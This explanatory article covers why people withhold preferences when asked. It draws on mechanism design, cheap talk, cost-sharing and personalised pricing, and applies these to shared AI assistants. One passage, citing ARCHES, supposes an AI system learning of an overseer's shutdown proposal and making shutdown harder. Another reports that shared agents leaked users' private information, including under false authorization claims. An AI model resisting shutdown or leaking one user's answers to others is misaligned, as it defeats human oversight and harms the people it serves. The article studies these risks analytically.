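# Strategic withholding of preferences when a system elicits people's values

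## Why people hold back when a system asks what they value

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want so that a decision can take it into account. Auctions, elections, wage bargaining and the training of AI models all depend on it. People who know that someone is gathering this information care how it will be used, and they sometimes do better by saying little. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as part of mechanism design, the study of rules for making decisions among people who each know something the others do not.

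Suppose a company uses one AI assistant to arrange meetings. The assistant asks four employees when they are free and which times they would rather avoid. One has a job interview elsewhere on Tuesday morning. Another could manage Friday at six, but suspects that saying so will get the meeting scheduled then. Both have a true and useful answer, and both would like to know whether only the software will read it or the manager who called the meeting will too. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, used meeting scheduling as one of their tests of shared assistants. In their set-up, each user has a private session, and the assistant reads all the sessions and decides what to write into a context that others can see. The assistant may therefore have more information than any of its users, who each receive only updates on their own requests and on changes to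 the shared context.

The employees' worry has some basis. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models and found that privacy violations increased as conversations went on. Their privacy test used simulated users and included trickery, such as false claims of authorization, so it is better evidence that privacy protections can fail than of how often they do in an ordinary office. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) found that, even without trickery, giving a shared agent the profiles of several users helped it match remarks to the right person but also led it to use more information that nobody had revealed in the shared conversation. People adjust what they share with such systems. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) were generally content to let an AI remember harmless facts about their tasks, but kept sensitive matters from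 it.

### The basic terms

The four employees are *stakeholders*, the people or groups whose preferences the system is meant to learn and whom the decision affects. The *elicitor* is the person, organisation or software that collects the information, here the assistant and the company behind it. A stakeholder's *type* is everything they privately know about their own preferences that bears on the decision, such as the job interview or a dislike of Friday evenings.

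A *mechanism* is the announced rule that turns stakeholders' messages into a decision and, sometimes, payments. The concept comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, and *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) surveys his work. A mechanism's *aggregation rule* is the part that combines people's stated preferences into one decision, for instance "take the slot that the most people accept".

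A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The rule about slots is not strategyproof, because an employee who could do Friday but prefers Thursday may get Thursday by leaving Friday off the list. *Incentive compatible* is a broader term for any mechanism in which truthful reporting is a best response, often assuming that everyone else is truthful too. Hurwicz originally used the term in the strict sense, and later authors loosened it. *Commitment* is the elicitor's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use the answers.

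### Silence, falsehood and not knowing

*Withholding* means giving no answer, a partial answer or a vague answer when a fuller true one was available, as when an employee writes "Fridays are difficult". *Misreporting* means giving a false answer, as when an employee writes "I am away on Friday" but is not. Formal models often treat the two alike, since each is a message that the stakeholder chooses because it is advantageous. The difference matters in practice because many people who would not lie to a colleague will readily leave something out, and because the elicitor can check a false statement against a calendar but has nothing to check in a vague one.

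Holding back a preference is different from not knowing what one wants. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the gap between what people do and what they prefer the "inversion problem" and attributes it to habit, tiredness and context as well as to strategy. Its example is a smart pantry that records a user eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers a preference for Doritos, when the user might prefer healthier food but give in to what is there. Promising confidentiality helps only where the cause is strategic, so it would achieve nothing with this user, who is not hiding anything.

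An observer sometimes cannot tell why a person is holding back. The operations researcher Michael Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a radio spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The bidder was neither bluffing nor unsure. Rothkopf (2007) points out in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* that the seller saw the bidding stop at $65 million and could not have known that the bidder's value was higher.

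### The revelation principle

Strategic answers don't necessarily defeat a system that elicits people's values. The central result here is the revelation principle. A bargaining example from the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), helps explain it. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $100 or $20 to the only buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them.

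If a seller values an object at $0 and the buyer is honest, telling the truth gets him $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims the object is worth $80 to him, he loses the sale to a buyer who values it at $20 but gets $90 from one who values it at $100. This raises his expected profit to $45, so he lies. If the buyer expects this lie, she does best by being honest, since admitting to a value of $100 at least lets her buy at $90. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them gains by changing only their own behaviour. The object sells for $90 if the buyer values it at $100, and otherwise does not sell.

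Suppose the mediator instead announces a sale at $90 if the buyer reports $100 and no sale if she reports $20, whatever the seller reports. Both parties can now be honest, and the outcome is the same as before. More generally, by the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any mechanism can be reproduced by a *direct* mechanism (one where people simply report their types) in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

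The proof starts with an equilibrium of the original mechanism, in which a stakeholder of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). The message may be true, false, vague or blank. In a new mechanism, the stakeholder reports a type, and the mechanism does whatever the old one would have done on receiving the matching message. Reporting *t* now has the same effect as sending *m*(*t*) did, and falsely reporting *t′* has the same effect as sending *m*(*t′*). Because the original was an equilibrium, a stakeholder of type *t* could not have gained by sending *m*(*t′*), and so would not gain by lying to the new mechanism either. The same argument applies to every stakeholder, with the others' behaviour held fixed.

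When people withhold preferences, the construction works like an agent who keeps quiet on their behalf. An employee who would have left Friday off the list can tell the new mechanism about Friday, because it will proceed as if Friday had not come up, so honesty does not improve the outcome. Myerson's bargaining example shows how much the outcome can be improved. Under the best plan, a sale between one eager party and one reluctant one goes through only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant party no profit. The eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. Securing this honesty means that a sale that would have benefited someone fails to happen with probability 1/12, and no equilibrium of any mediation plan does better.

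The revelation principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but the Royal Swedish Academy notes that the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes, and people may end up in one of those.

### What the principle assumes

The proof holds only if the system eliciting preferences keeps its commitments, the answers have no use outside the mechanism, communication takes no time or effort, and people know their own preferences. Withholding returns when any of these conditions fails.

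The designer's ability to commit matters most, because a truthful direct mechanism can leave the designer knowing everything. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can commit to today's rules but not tomorrow's. If the designer learns the stakeholder's type today and cannot promise to ignore it tomorrow, the stakeholder may have reason to misreport today. Economists call a common form of this problem the ratchet effect. Doval and Skreta recover a version of the revelation principle by having the mechanism also determine what the designer learns. The stakeholder reports truthfully to the mechanism, which gives the designer only a limited signal about the type. The mechanism withholds the information instead of the stakeholder, who has to trust it to do so.

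Some elicitors cannot be trusted to follow even their current rules. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is safe if all the bids are real. In Rothkopf's example, the top bid is $15 and the runner-up bid is $10, and a seller who invents a $14 bid collects an extra $4. A bidder who fears this has reason to bid less than the item is worth to her.

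Rothkopf also gives the clearest example of outsiders using what a bid reveals. A government agency takes bids for a construction project. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the next-lowest bid. A contractor bids its true cost of $100 million and the next bid is $150 million, so the contractor stands to make $50 million. The agency opens the bids in public. The contractor must then negotiate with banks, unions and licensing boards that all know it has $50 million to spare, and it wishes it had bid higher. If third parties can capture part of the gain that a bid reveals, bidders will on average raise their bids by the captured amount, and the agency ends up paying for it. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) gives disincentives to truthful bidding and fear of cheating as important reasons such auctions seldom occur.

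The other participants count as outsiders too. Myerson's mediator hears each party separately and in confidence, and the best plan in his example depends on that confidentiality. If the eager seller learned that the buyer had admitted to a value of $100, he would expect about $67 from lying and $50 from honesty. A shared assistant that leaks one user's answer to another creates the same incentive to lie.

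People may hold back when answering takes even a little effort or money. Rothkopf describes a Vickrey auction in which one bidder's value lies anywhere between 0 and 10 and her rival's anywhere between 5 and 10. When her value is below 5, she cannot win, so an honest bid gains her nothing. If bidding has even a tiny cost, she stays silent, and the seller's expected revenue drops from about 4.58 to 3.33 because her losing bids would have set the price. Full answers can also be very long: a bidder for combinations of 20 items would have over a million combinations to value. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows more generally that truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium when sending one's whole type is too burdensome. Shortening the questionnaire does not necessarily solve the problem, since, as *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) observes, the revelation principle need not hold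 when the designer may elicit only limited information. Asking questions one after another can also change the incentive to be truthful, even under a strategyproof rule.

People can't be assumed to know their own preferences when working them out takes effort. Rothkopf cites a model by Larson and Sandholm in which bidders spend effort estimating their own values and may also spend effort estimating their rivals'. In that model, no reasonable strategy is best regardless of what others do, even in a Vickrey auction. A stakeholder may therefore give a vague answer only because they did not think the question was worth the effort.

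The revelation principle also assumes, less obviously, that anyone can send any message. Documents and other evidence rule out some lies, which often helps the elicitor but can also invalidate the principle's proof. Suppose A can pass for B and B can pass for C, but A cannot pass for C. A rule that rewards everyone who claims to be C will reward B and exclude A. A truthful version of the rule would have to reward people who say they are B, and then A would claim to be B. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that where the principle fails in this way, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard (no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time), even with only two possible outcomes.

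### One AI system serving several people

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) applied these concerns to an AI system that helps several parties agree on a plan despite conflicting values. They wanted the system to use what it learns from stakeholders in such a way that stakeholders "do not individually regret sharing information with the system". They modelled this on the honest bidder in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which generalises Vickrey's and charges each person for the loss their report imposes on the others. They added that stakeholders may fear upsetting one another, and may need assurance that nobody will unfairly punish them for unusual preferences or exploit confusions in their beliefs.

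The comparison with auctions explains only part of why people hold back. An honest bidder in a VCG auction has no regrets about the decision or the payment, but Rothkopf's contractor bid honestly in one and regretted it because of what happened afterwards. People who reveal their values honestly can likewise be punished or exploited later. Critch and Krueger suggest letting stakeholders speak privately to the AI system alone, perhaps with methods adapted from differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. They grant that this requires a high level of trust in the system, so their suggestion also depends on the commitment assumption.

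People sometimes hold back because they fear how the system itself will respond to what they say. Critch and Krueger imagine a member of an oversight committee who suspects that an AI system should be shut down but hesitates to say so, fearing that the proposal will fail and that the system will learn of it and make shutdown harder. They propose designing the system so that its behaviour does not depend on the committee's private discussions, even if it sees them. They also note that leaks might then go unnoticed, and the leaked material could accumulate and be used if the safeguard ever failed.

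Much of this difficulty disappears, at least in theory, when an AI system serves one person and shares their goal, because that person gains by teaching it as well as possible. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) analysed a system that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each of them cares only about their own. People can then gain by exaggerating. If an assistant sets the office temperature to the average of three requests, and two colleagues ask for 18 and 20 degrees, someone who wants 22 can get it by asking for 28. Fickinger and colleagues showed that, for a common family of methods for learning from demonstrations, a person can quickly compute the exaggeration that benefits them most.

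They also found that people stop gaining from misrepresenting their preferences when they reveal them through work that has consequences for themselves. A false demonstration then harms them directly, and if they give those consequences enough weight, honesty is best under any rule. Smaller weights also help. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, the share of cases open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth once voters cared as much about the direct effect of their own choice as about the result. An employee who only types preferences into a scheduling assistant isn't directly affected by the answer itself.

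## Working out who gains by saying little

An elicitor can often predict who will hold back by auditing incentives before asking any questions. For each stakeholder and question, the elicitor writes down who will see the answer, what each of those people can do with it, and how the stakeholder will fare after answering fully, partly or not at all. A stakeholder who does best by answering fully needs only a clear question. Anyone else has a reason to hold back, and the elicitor should identify that reason before choosing a remedy.

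The employee who could manage Friday at six gains by telling the scheduling assistant only if she badly wants the meeting this week and suspects no other slot will suit everyone. If she writes "Fridays are difficult", the assistant will probably try other days first. If she doesn't mention Friday, the result depends on whether the assistant treats an unlisted slot as free or taken.

### Who sees the answer and whether it matters

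The list of people who see an answer should include those who can work it out. A manager who never reads the employees' messages still sees which slot the assistant chose. Behaviour can also reveal preferences. *A (dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes a simulation in which a buyer's actions are signals to a seller, and each can reason about the other's reasoning. Buyers that simply maximised their own reward came to act in ways that revealed less about what they wanted, and the sellers became suspicious of them.

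An extra reader sometimes makes people more candid. In *Lecture 4*, notes for a game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) points out that speaking publicly can make a person credible if she wants to mislead two listeners in opposite directions. Suppose an employee wants to exaggerate her loyalty to the person who decides promotions and play it down to the person who sets retention bonuses. If both read the same answer, distorting it to help her with one would hurt her with the other, so she has less reason to distort it. Privacy is better when she trusts only one listener, since she may tell neither anything if both can hear.

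Carson, Groves and Machina (2000), in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*, assume that people answering a survey decide whether they care about what their answers might influence, whether the scenario is plausible, and how the agency is likely to use the results. A question is *consequential* for someone who thinks the answer might affect what the agency does and who cares about the result. A question about a new low-nicotine cigarette may be inconsequential for a non-smoker, who may not care whether it comes to market. According to Carson and colleagues, economic theory gives no reason to expect people with nothing to gain or lose to tell the truth, although they may be truthful and researchers sometimes assume they will be. An elicitor therefore can't conclude that an answer will be honest just because it changes nothing for the stakeholder.

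### Reasons for holding back

The most obvious reason people hold back is to avoid worse terms. If a shopper reveals her reservation value, the most she would pay, the seller may set a price just below it. A negotiator who reveals the worst deal he would accept may get no better offer.

Others want to steer a joint decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts how likely an extreme storm is and spends on flood barriers in proportion to their average estimate. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from a high estimate, while one whose property would lose value next to a barrier gains from a low one. The city pays the experts for accuracy once it knows whether the storm came. Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no finite budget for these payments can guarantee the decision the city would make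 if it knew the experts' true beliefs. A small lie costs an expert almost nothing in accuracy payments but shifts the decision in direct proportion to its size, so an expert with a stake in the decision always gains by lying a little.

They also worked out how large the distortion can get. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the worst case is

(*γ*/*β*) × (*ℓ*²/*n*),

where *γ* is the experts' total stake in the decision, *β* is the payment budget, *ℓ* is how strongly spending responds to the average estimate, and *n* is the number of experts. Doubling the responsiveness quadruples the distortion, and doubling the number of experts halves it. The model concerns beliefs rather than preferences, but stakeholders who report their own preferences usually have a stake in the decision too. The audit should therefore record how far one person's answer can move the result.

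People who expect to share the cost of something have a reason to understate how much they want it. Others value privacy for its own sake and would keep a medical appointment to themselves even if nobody could use the information against them. Promising them that the answer won't affect their pay doesn't address this, but letting them mark a slot as unavailable without giving a reason may be enough. Some people say little because answering takes effort. Carson and colleagues note that how much a person has at stake generally doesn't change which answer serves them best, but it can affect whether they take part, so people with little at stake may be missing from the results.

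### Whether saying little pays in general

Agents sometimes gain by revealing as little as possible about what they want, since a listener who knows more can exploit them, but this depends on what the listener will do with the answer. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this in *Cheap Talk*, a paper about statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In their example, a company, Rayco, must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely.

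In the first example, Sally wants the job that matches her ability. Her payoff is 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from a mismatch. Rayco also wants a match. If she says nothing, Rayco does best on average by giving her the undemanding job, so a highly able Sally gets 0 instead of 2. Silence never helps her here, and she has no reason to lie.

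In the second example, the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. Rayco can't learn anything from what she says, because she would claim high ability either way, so it again gives her the undemanding job. If her ability really is high, she loses by this and would gladly reveal her ability if she could prove it. Some people therefore lose from the elicitor's ignorance even when it can't learn anything from what they say.

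Wolitzky states the two extremes more generally. If speaker and listener rank the possible decisions the same way, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. If one side's gain always equals the other's loss, every equilibrium leaves both as well off as if the speaker had said nothing informative. Many real cases fall between these extremes, and in them people can gain by staying silent even when they share an important goal with the elicitor.

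Farrell and Rabin show this with their right-to-silence game. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and both she and Rayco want that one done. If she tells Rayco which it is, Rayco hires her for it at a modest salary, which gives her 2 and Rayco 5. If she won't say, and Rayco thinks the tasks are equally likely to be the right one, guessing would give Rayco only 1.5 on average. Rayco does better by hiring her as a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself, which gives each of them 3. Sally gains 1 by keeping quiet, and Rayco loses 2.

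Lying would not help Sally in this game, since naming the wrong task gets her a payoff of only 1. An elicitor who checked only whether she could gain by lying would wrongly expect her to be open, so the audit has to compare the full answer with silence as well as with a lie. Rayco could get the information by committing to hire her for the first task unless she asked for the second, but without commitment it would abandon that plan as soon as she refused to answer.

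### How much people reveal when interests partly differ

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when two parties want similar but not identical things. Suppose a company's budgeting system asks a team how much of a $1 million fund it needs. Let *m* be the team's true need as a share of the fund. The system has no information about *m* except that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system chooses a grant *y*, and its loss is (*y* − *m*)², which is smallest when the grant equals the team's need. The team would like somewhat more, and its loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, which measures how far apart their interests are. The system can't check the team's answer or commit to a formula in advance, so it chooses the grant that minimizes its expected loss given the answer.

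If *b* is 0.05, the team always wants $50,000 more than it needs, so the system can't rely on exact figures. A team that needs $300,000 would ask for $350,000 if the system accepted its figure. If the system deducted $50,000 from every request, the team would ask for $400,000, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that an answer can still be informative without being precise. If the system accepts only a few rough answers, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the team.

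Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of teaching slides, works out where the boundaries between the rough answers must lie. Call them *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₙ = 1, where *N* is the number of distinguishable answers. On hearing that the need lies between two neighbouring boundaries, the system grants the midpoint. A team whose need is exactly *a*ᵢ must be indifferent between the answer below and the answer above. Its ideal grant, *a*ᵢ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives

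*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*.

Each interval is thus 4*b* wider than the one below it. The solution is *a*ᵢ = *a*₁*i* + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*. Since the last boundary is 1 and *a*₁ must be positive, *N* answers are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three answers and 1.2 for four, so the team can convey at most three. Setting the third boundary to 1 gives *a*₁ = 0.133 and *a*₂ = 0.467. A team that needs less than about $133,000 says "low" and gets $67,000. One that needs between $133,000 and $467,000 says "medium" and gets $300,000, and one that needs more says "high" and gets $733,000. Consider a team that needs $100,000 and would like $150,000. "Low" leaves it $83,000 short of what it would like, but "medium" would give it $150,000 too much, so it says "low". (In this model a team dislikes an excessive grant as much as an inadequate one,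 perhaps because it would have to justify the spending.)

Two distinguishable answers are possible only if *b* is less than 0.25. When *b* is 0.25 or above, the system learns nothing and grants $500,000 whatever the team says.

The rough answers withhold information, since they are true but vague. Adding more options to the form wouldn't make them more precise, because the difference in interests limits their precision. The intervals are narrowest at the bottom because a team known to want extra money is more believable when it says it needs little.

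Both sides lose from the vagueness. By Jiang's formula, the system's expected loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, and the team's is higher by *b*². These losses are about 0.016 and 0.018 with three answers, and 0.083 and 0.086 with no information. If the team could bind itself to tell the exact truth, its expected loss would be only 0.0025, so it would prefer to do that before it knows its own need. It withholds because the system would have no reason to believe a precise answer, and it is worse off on average as a result.

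Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof. A bigger difficulty in applying the model is that it also has an equilibrium in which the team answers at random and the system ignores the answers. Farrell and Rabin consider such an outcome implausible when people share a language and have some reason to be believed. They add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. In one bargaining experiment they cite, people who could talk beforehand captured more of the possible gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers.

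The model also assumes that there is only one thing to find out. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which would suit the buyer better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both buyer and seller. Similarly, a team that always wants more money might give an unreliable figure for its needs but an honest answer about which of two projects matters more. This works only if the team doesn't care which project the system thinks is more important, apart from wanting the better one to go ahead. Wolitzky warns that such equilibria may break down if the speaker has even a slight preference of their own between the options.

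### Avoiding a share of the cost

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson described another reason for saying little. He was writing about goods such as street lighting, which everyone can use once somebody has paid for them. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes him as saying that it is in each person's selfish interest "to pretend to have less interest in a given collective consumption activity" than they really have. Economists call this free-riding.

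Suppose a project costs 100 and four parties each value it at 40. An organiser asks each party what the project is worth to them, goes ahead if the stated values add up to at least 100, and divides the cost in proportion to those values. If all four are honest, the total is 160, and each pays 25 and gains 15.

Suppose one party states 0, or leaves the form blank, which the organiser counts as 0. The other three still state 120 between them, so the project goes ahead. The silent party pays nothing and gains 40, which is 25 more than before. The others pay 33.33 each and gain only 6.67. If a second party does the same, the total falls to 80 and the project fails. All four parties then miss the gain of 15 each would have had if everyone had been honest.

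A partial answer can be safer than silence. If one party has already stated 0, a second can say that the project is worth "at least 20", which brings the total to exactly 100, so the project goes ahead. The second party pays 20 instead of 33.33, while the two honest parties pay 40 each and gain nothing. The four might also all state 25. Each would then pay 25, the same as if all were honest, and none could gain by changing only their own answer. But the organiser would think the project was worth only 100 instead of 160, and might wrongly drop it if the cost rose to 110.

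Changing how the organiser uses the answers can reverse the incentive. If each party had to pay 25 whatever it said, a party that valued the project at 40 would have no reason to understate that value and might exaggerate it to ensure the project went ahead. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, make the same point about surveys that ask how much people would pay for a public good. Supporters may overstate the amount if they think the total will decide whether the project happens, and understate it if they think their answer will set their own bill. The same wording may produce either response, so the audit has to cover how people believe their answers will be used.

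There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In an online survey, Zawojska and Krawczyk asked people the most they would pay in extra tax each year for five years to fund a plan for solar panels in Warsaw's stations and parks. People who answered under a reward scheme designed to encourage honesty stated significantly higher amounts than those who answered in the usual way. This is what one would expect if people in ordinary surveys understate their values to keep their taxes down, although nobody knows the respondents' true values. Zawojska and Krawczyk also cite a laboratory experiment by Vossler and Zawojska in which several common question formats gave statistically indistinguishable values once the researchers had designed each so that truthful answers were best for the respondent.

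Samuelson's warning led many economists to distrust surveys altogether. Carson and colleagues think these economists were wrong to equate strategic behaviour with lying. A strategic person gives whichever answer serves them best, and under many rules that is the truthful answer.

### An audit to fill in

The table applies the audit to the Friday meeting and to one of the four parties sharing a cost. The figures for the second case assume that the other three parties answer honestly. Readers can use the last column for their own case, with a separate copy for each stakeholder and question.

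| What to write down | Friday meeting | Shared project | Your case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder and question | Employee: "When are you free?" | One of four parties: "What is this worth to you?" | |
| Who will see or infer the answer | The assistant, and perhaps the manager | The organiser, and the other parties from their bills | |
| What they can do with it | Schedule Friday at six, now or in future | Approve or drop the project, and set this party's share | |
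| Result of a full answer | May get the Friday slot | Pays 25, gains 15 | |
| Result of a partial answer | "Fridays are difficult": other days come first | "At least 20": pays 14.29, gains 25.71 | |
| Result of no answer | Depends on whether unlisted slots count as free | Pays 0, gains 40, but the project fails if another party does the same | |
| Result of a false answer | "I am away": avoids Friday unless someone checks | "It is worth 0": same as no answer | |
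| Likely motive | Steering a joint decision | Avoiding a share of the cost | |

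## How disclosed preferences are used against the people who disclosed them

Shops and negotiating partners can exploit what a person reveals, and outsiders can sometimes get the same information without asking her. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that data brokers sell businesses detailed profiles of consumers, and that the supermarket chain Kroger tracks what members of its loyalty scheme buy and sells the data for targeted advertising. Kroger denies using personal data to set prices. The damage depends on what the recipient can do with the information, and disclosure sometimes leaves people better off.

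### Charging people what they would pay

Suppose a seller with no competitors offers a product to 100 shoppers who each want one. Their values for it range evenly from $0 to $1, and it costs nothing to make. The seller knows the range but not which shopper has which value. At a price of *p* dollars, 100(1 − *p*) shoppers buy, so the seller earns 100*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the price is $0.50. The surplus of the 50 shoppers who buy at that price, meaning what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, totals $12.50, or an average of $0.125 across all 100 shoppers.

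If the seller knew every shopper's exact value, it would charge each of them that amount. All 100 would buy, but none would have any surplus.

Letting shoppers choose whether to disclose how much they would pay doesn't help them if they must reveal everything or nothing. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) compares this choice to the one between "track" and "do not track" on a website. Suppose there are 100 shoppers, and the most each would pay (her value) is spread evenly between $0 and $1. A shopper who discloses her value is charged all of it, so everyone whose value exceeds the price for silent shoppers stays silent. That price can't fall below $0.50, which is what the seller would charge if it knew nothing about individual shoppers. If it were $0.40, the 60 shoppers with higher values would all be silent, and the seller could earn $25 from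 them by charging $0.50 instead of $24 by charging $0.40. No shopper therefore does better than if the seller knew nothing. Some may do worse, because in another equilibrium the seller assumes that anyone silent has a value of $1, and everyone discloses.

### Proving a range instead of a value

Shoppers can do better if they are able to prove that their value lies within a range they choose. Ali and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the ranges are $0.50 to $1, $0.25 to $0.50 and so on, halving each time. Each shopper proves which range she is in, and the seller charges her the lowest value in it.

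The seller charges so little because a higher price would lose too many sales. It earns $25 from the 50 shoppers in the top range by charging $0.50, but would earn only $24 by charging $0.60, because ten of them wouldn't buy. The same reasoning applies to each lower range. A shopper with a value of $0.80 would like to pay $0.25, but she can't prove that her value is below $0.50. If she proves another range, such as $0.70 to $0.90, the seller assumes the highest value in it and charges her $0.90. A shopper with a value of $0.51 has no reason to distinguish herself from one with a value of $0.99, because both already pay $0.50.

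A range *w* dollars wide contains a fraction *w* of the shoppers, who keep *w*/2 dollars each on average, so it contributes *w*²/2 to the average surplus. Adding these contributions gives (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …)/2 = 1/6. The table gives the totals for 100 shoppers.

| What the seller learns | Shoppers' surplus | Seller's revenue | Value lost because some don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.50 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
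| Every exact value | $0 | $50.00 | $0 |
| Ranges that halve | $16.67 | $33.33 | $0 |

No shopper is worse off than under the single price, because those with values above $0.50 pay the same as before and the others can now afford to buy. Ali and colleagues show that no other equilibrium gives shoppers a higher average surplus in this example, although the seller still gets two-thirds of the total gain.

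The seller doesn't have to commit to its prices, because charging the lowest value in each range is in its own interest. But shoppers could still end up in the equilibrium where everyone reveals everything, so somebody has to coordinate them on the better one. Shoppers also need a way to prove that their value falls within a range. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could verify facts such as a customer's age or income bracket without passing on the rest of her data. A student card already works roughly like this, because it shows that the holder belongs to a group that can usually pay less, but not how much that particular student would pay.

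### Competing sellers and data platforms

Competition makes even all-or-nothing disclosure useful, as long as shoppers can disclose to one seller and not another. Ali and colleagues' example can be pictured as a two-mile street with a shop at each end. A shopper is equally likely to live anywhere along the street, and walking costs her $1 a mile. The product again costs nothing to make. If the shops don't know where she lives, both charge $2. If she lives 0.2 miles from the east shop, she buys there and spends $2.20, counting the walk.

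Now suppose she can prove her address to either shop. She shows it only to the west shop, which cuts its price to zero to try to win her business. The east shop sees that she has hidden her address and infers that she lives within half a mile. It charges her $1, because at a higher price some shoppers who hide their addresses would walk to the west shop instead. She spends $1.20, including the walk. Shoppers nearer the middle show their address to both shops. A shopper at the exact midpoint gets the product free and spends only $1, on the walk, instead of $3. Every shopper on the street gains. Ali and colleagues extend the result to more firms and to a broad class of preference distributions.

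Online marketplaces often control the data about their sellers' customers. *The Source of Data Value* (Liu, Lu and Wang, 2026) models a marketplace that takes a commission on sales and also sells two competing sellers access to information about customers. If the marketplace collects this information whether customers like it or not, a seller may buy access only because it would lose revenue if its rival alone had the data. The marketplace can profit from this even when both sellers earn less than they would if neither had the data.

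Sellers have no reason to fear a rival's exclusive access to customer data if customers can refuse to share it and still buy anonymously. Suppose only one seller has access. It can't commit to personalised offers before customers decide whether to share, so customers don't expect a better deal from sharing. They also at least slightly dislike sharing, so they all refuse. The seller's exclusive access is then worthless, and its rival has no reason to pay for protection. In this model, the marketplace can profit from offering the data service only if using it doesn't reduce the sellers' revenue.

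Customers can still lose, because sellers may raise revenue by charging anonymous customers more. Liu and colleagues find that this can happen when everyone was already buying, so dividing customers into groups adds no sales. Capping the anonymous price at what it would be without the data service protects every customer. The model assumes that sellers have no comparable source of information, but a seller that can buy profiles from a data broker may not need the customer's permission.

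### Revealing a limit in a negotiation

A negotiator who reveals her reservation value can lose nearly everything she stood to gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of two people bargaining over a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get it elsewhere for $2.00, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so any price in between benefits both. If each knows the other's limit, $1.50 is a natural compromise that leaves each $0.50 better off. If the seller knows the buyer's limit but she doesn't know his, he can demand $1.99 and refuse to lower the price. If she believes he won't lower it, her best option is to accept and gain one cent.

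People may reveal how much they would pay without stating it. Smalley reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-sharing company, who alleged that its app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. A low battery suggests that customers would accept a high fare, because they might have no other way home.

### What hiding priorities costs

Hiding priorities, unlike hiding limits, can harm both sides. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over delivery and a warranty. Fast delivery is worth 8 points to the buyer, and an extended warranty is worth 2. For the seller, avoiding fast delivery is worth 2 points, and avoiding the extended warranty is worth 8. If they hide these priorities and meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If they reveal them, they can agree on fast delivery without the extended warranty, and each gets 8.

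The buyer may still worry about revealing her preferences first. A seller who knows how much she wants fast delivery could pretend that providing it is a great sacrifice and ask for a higher price as well. If the increase lowers her total by 2 points, she still gets 6, which is better than the compromise. If it lowers her total by 4, she would have done better to keep quiet. She can reduce the risk by saying which issue matters more to her without revealing the worst deal she would accept.

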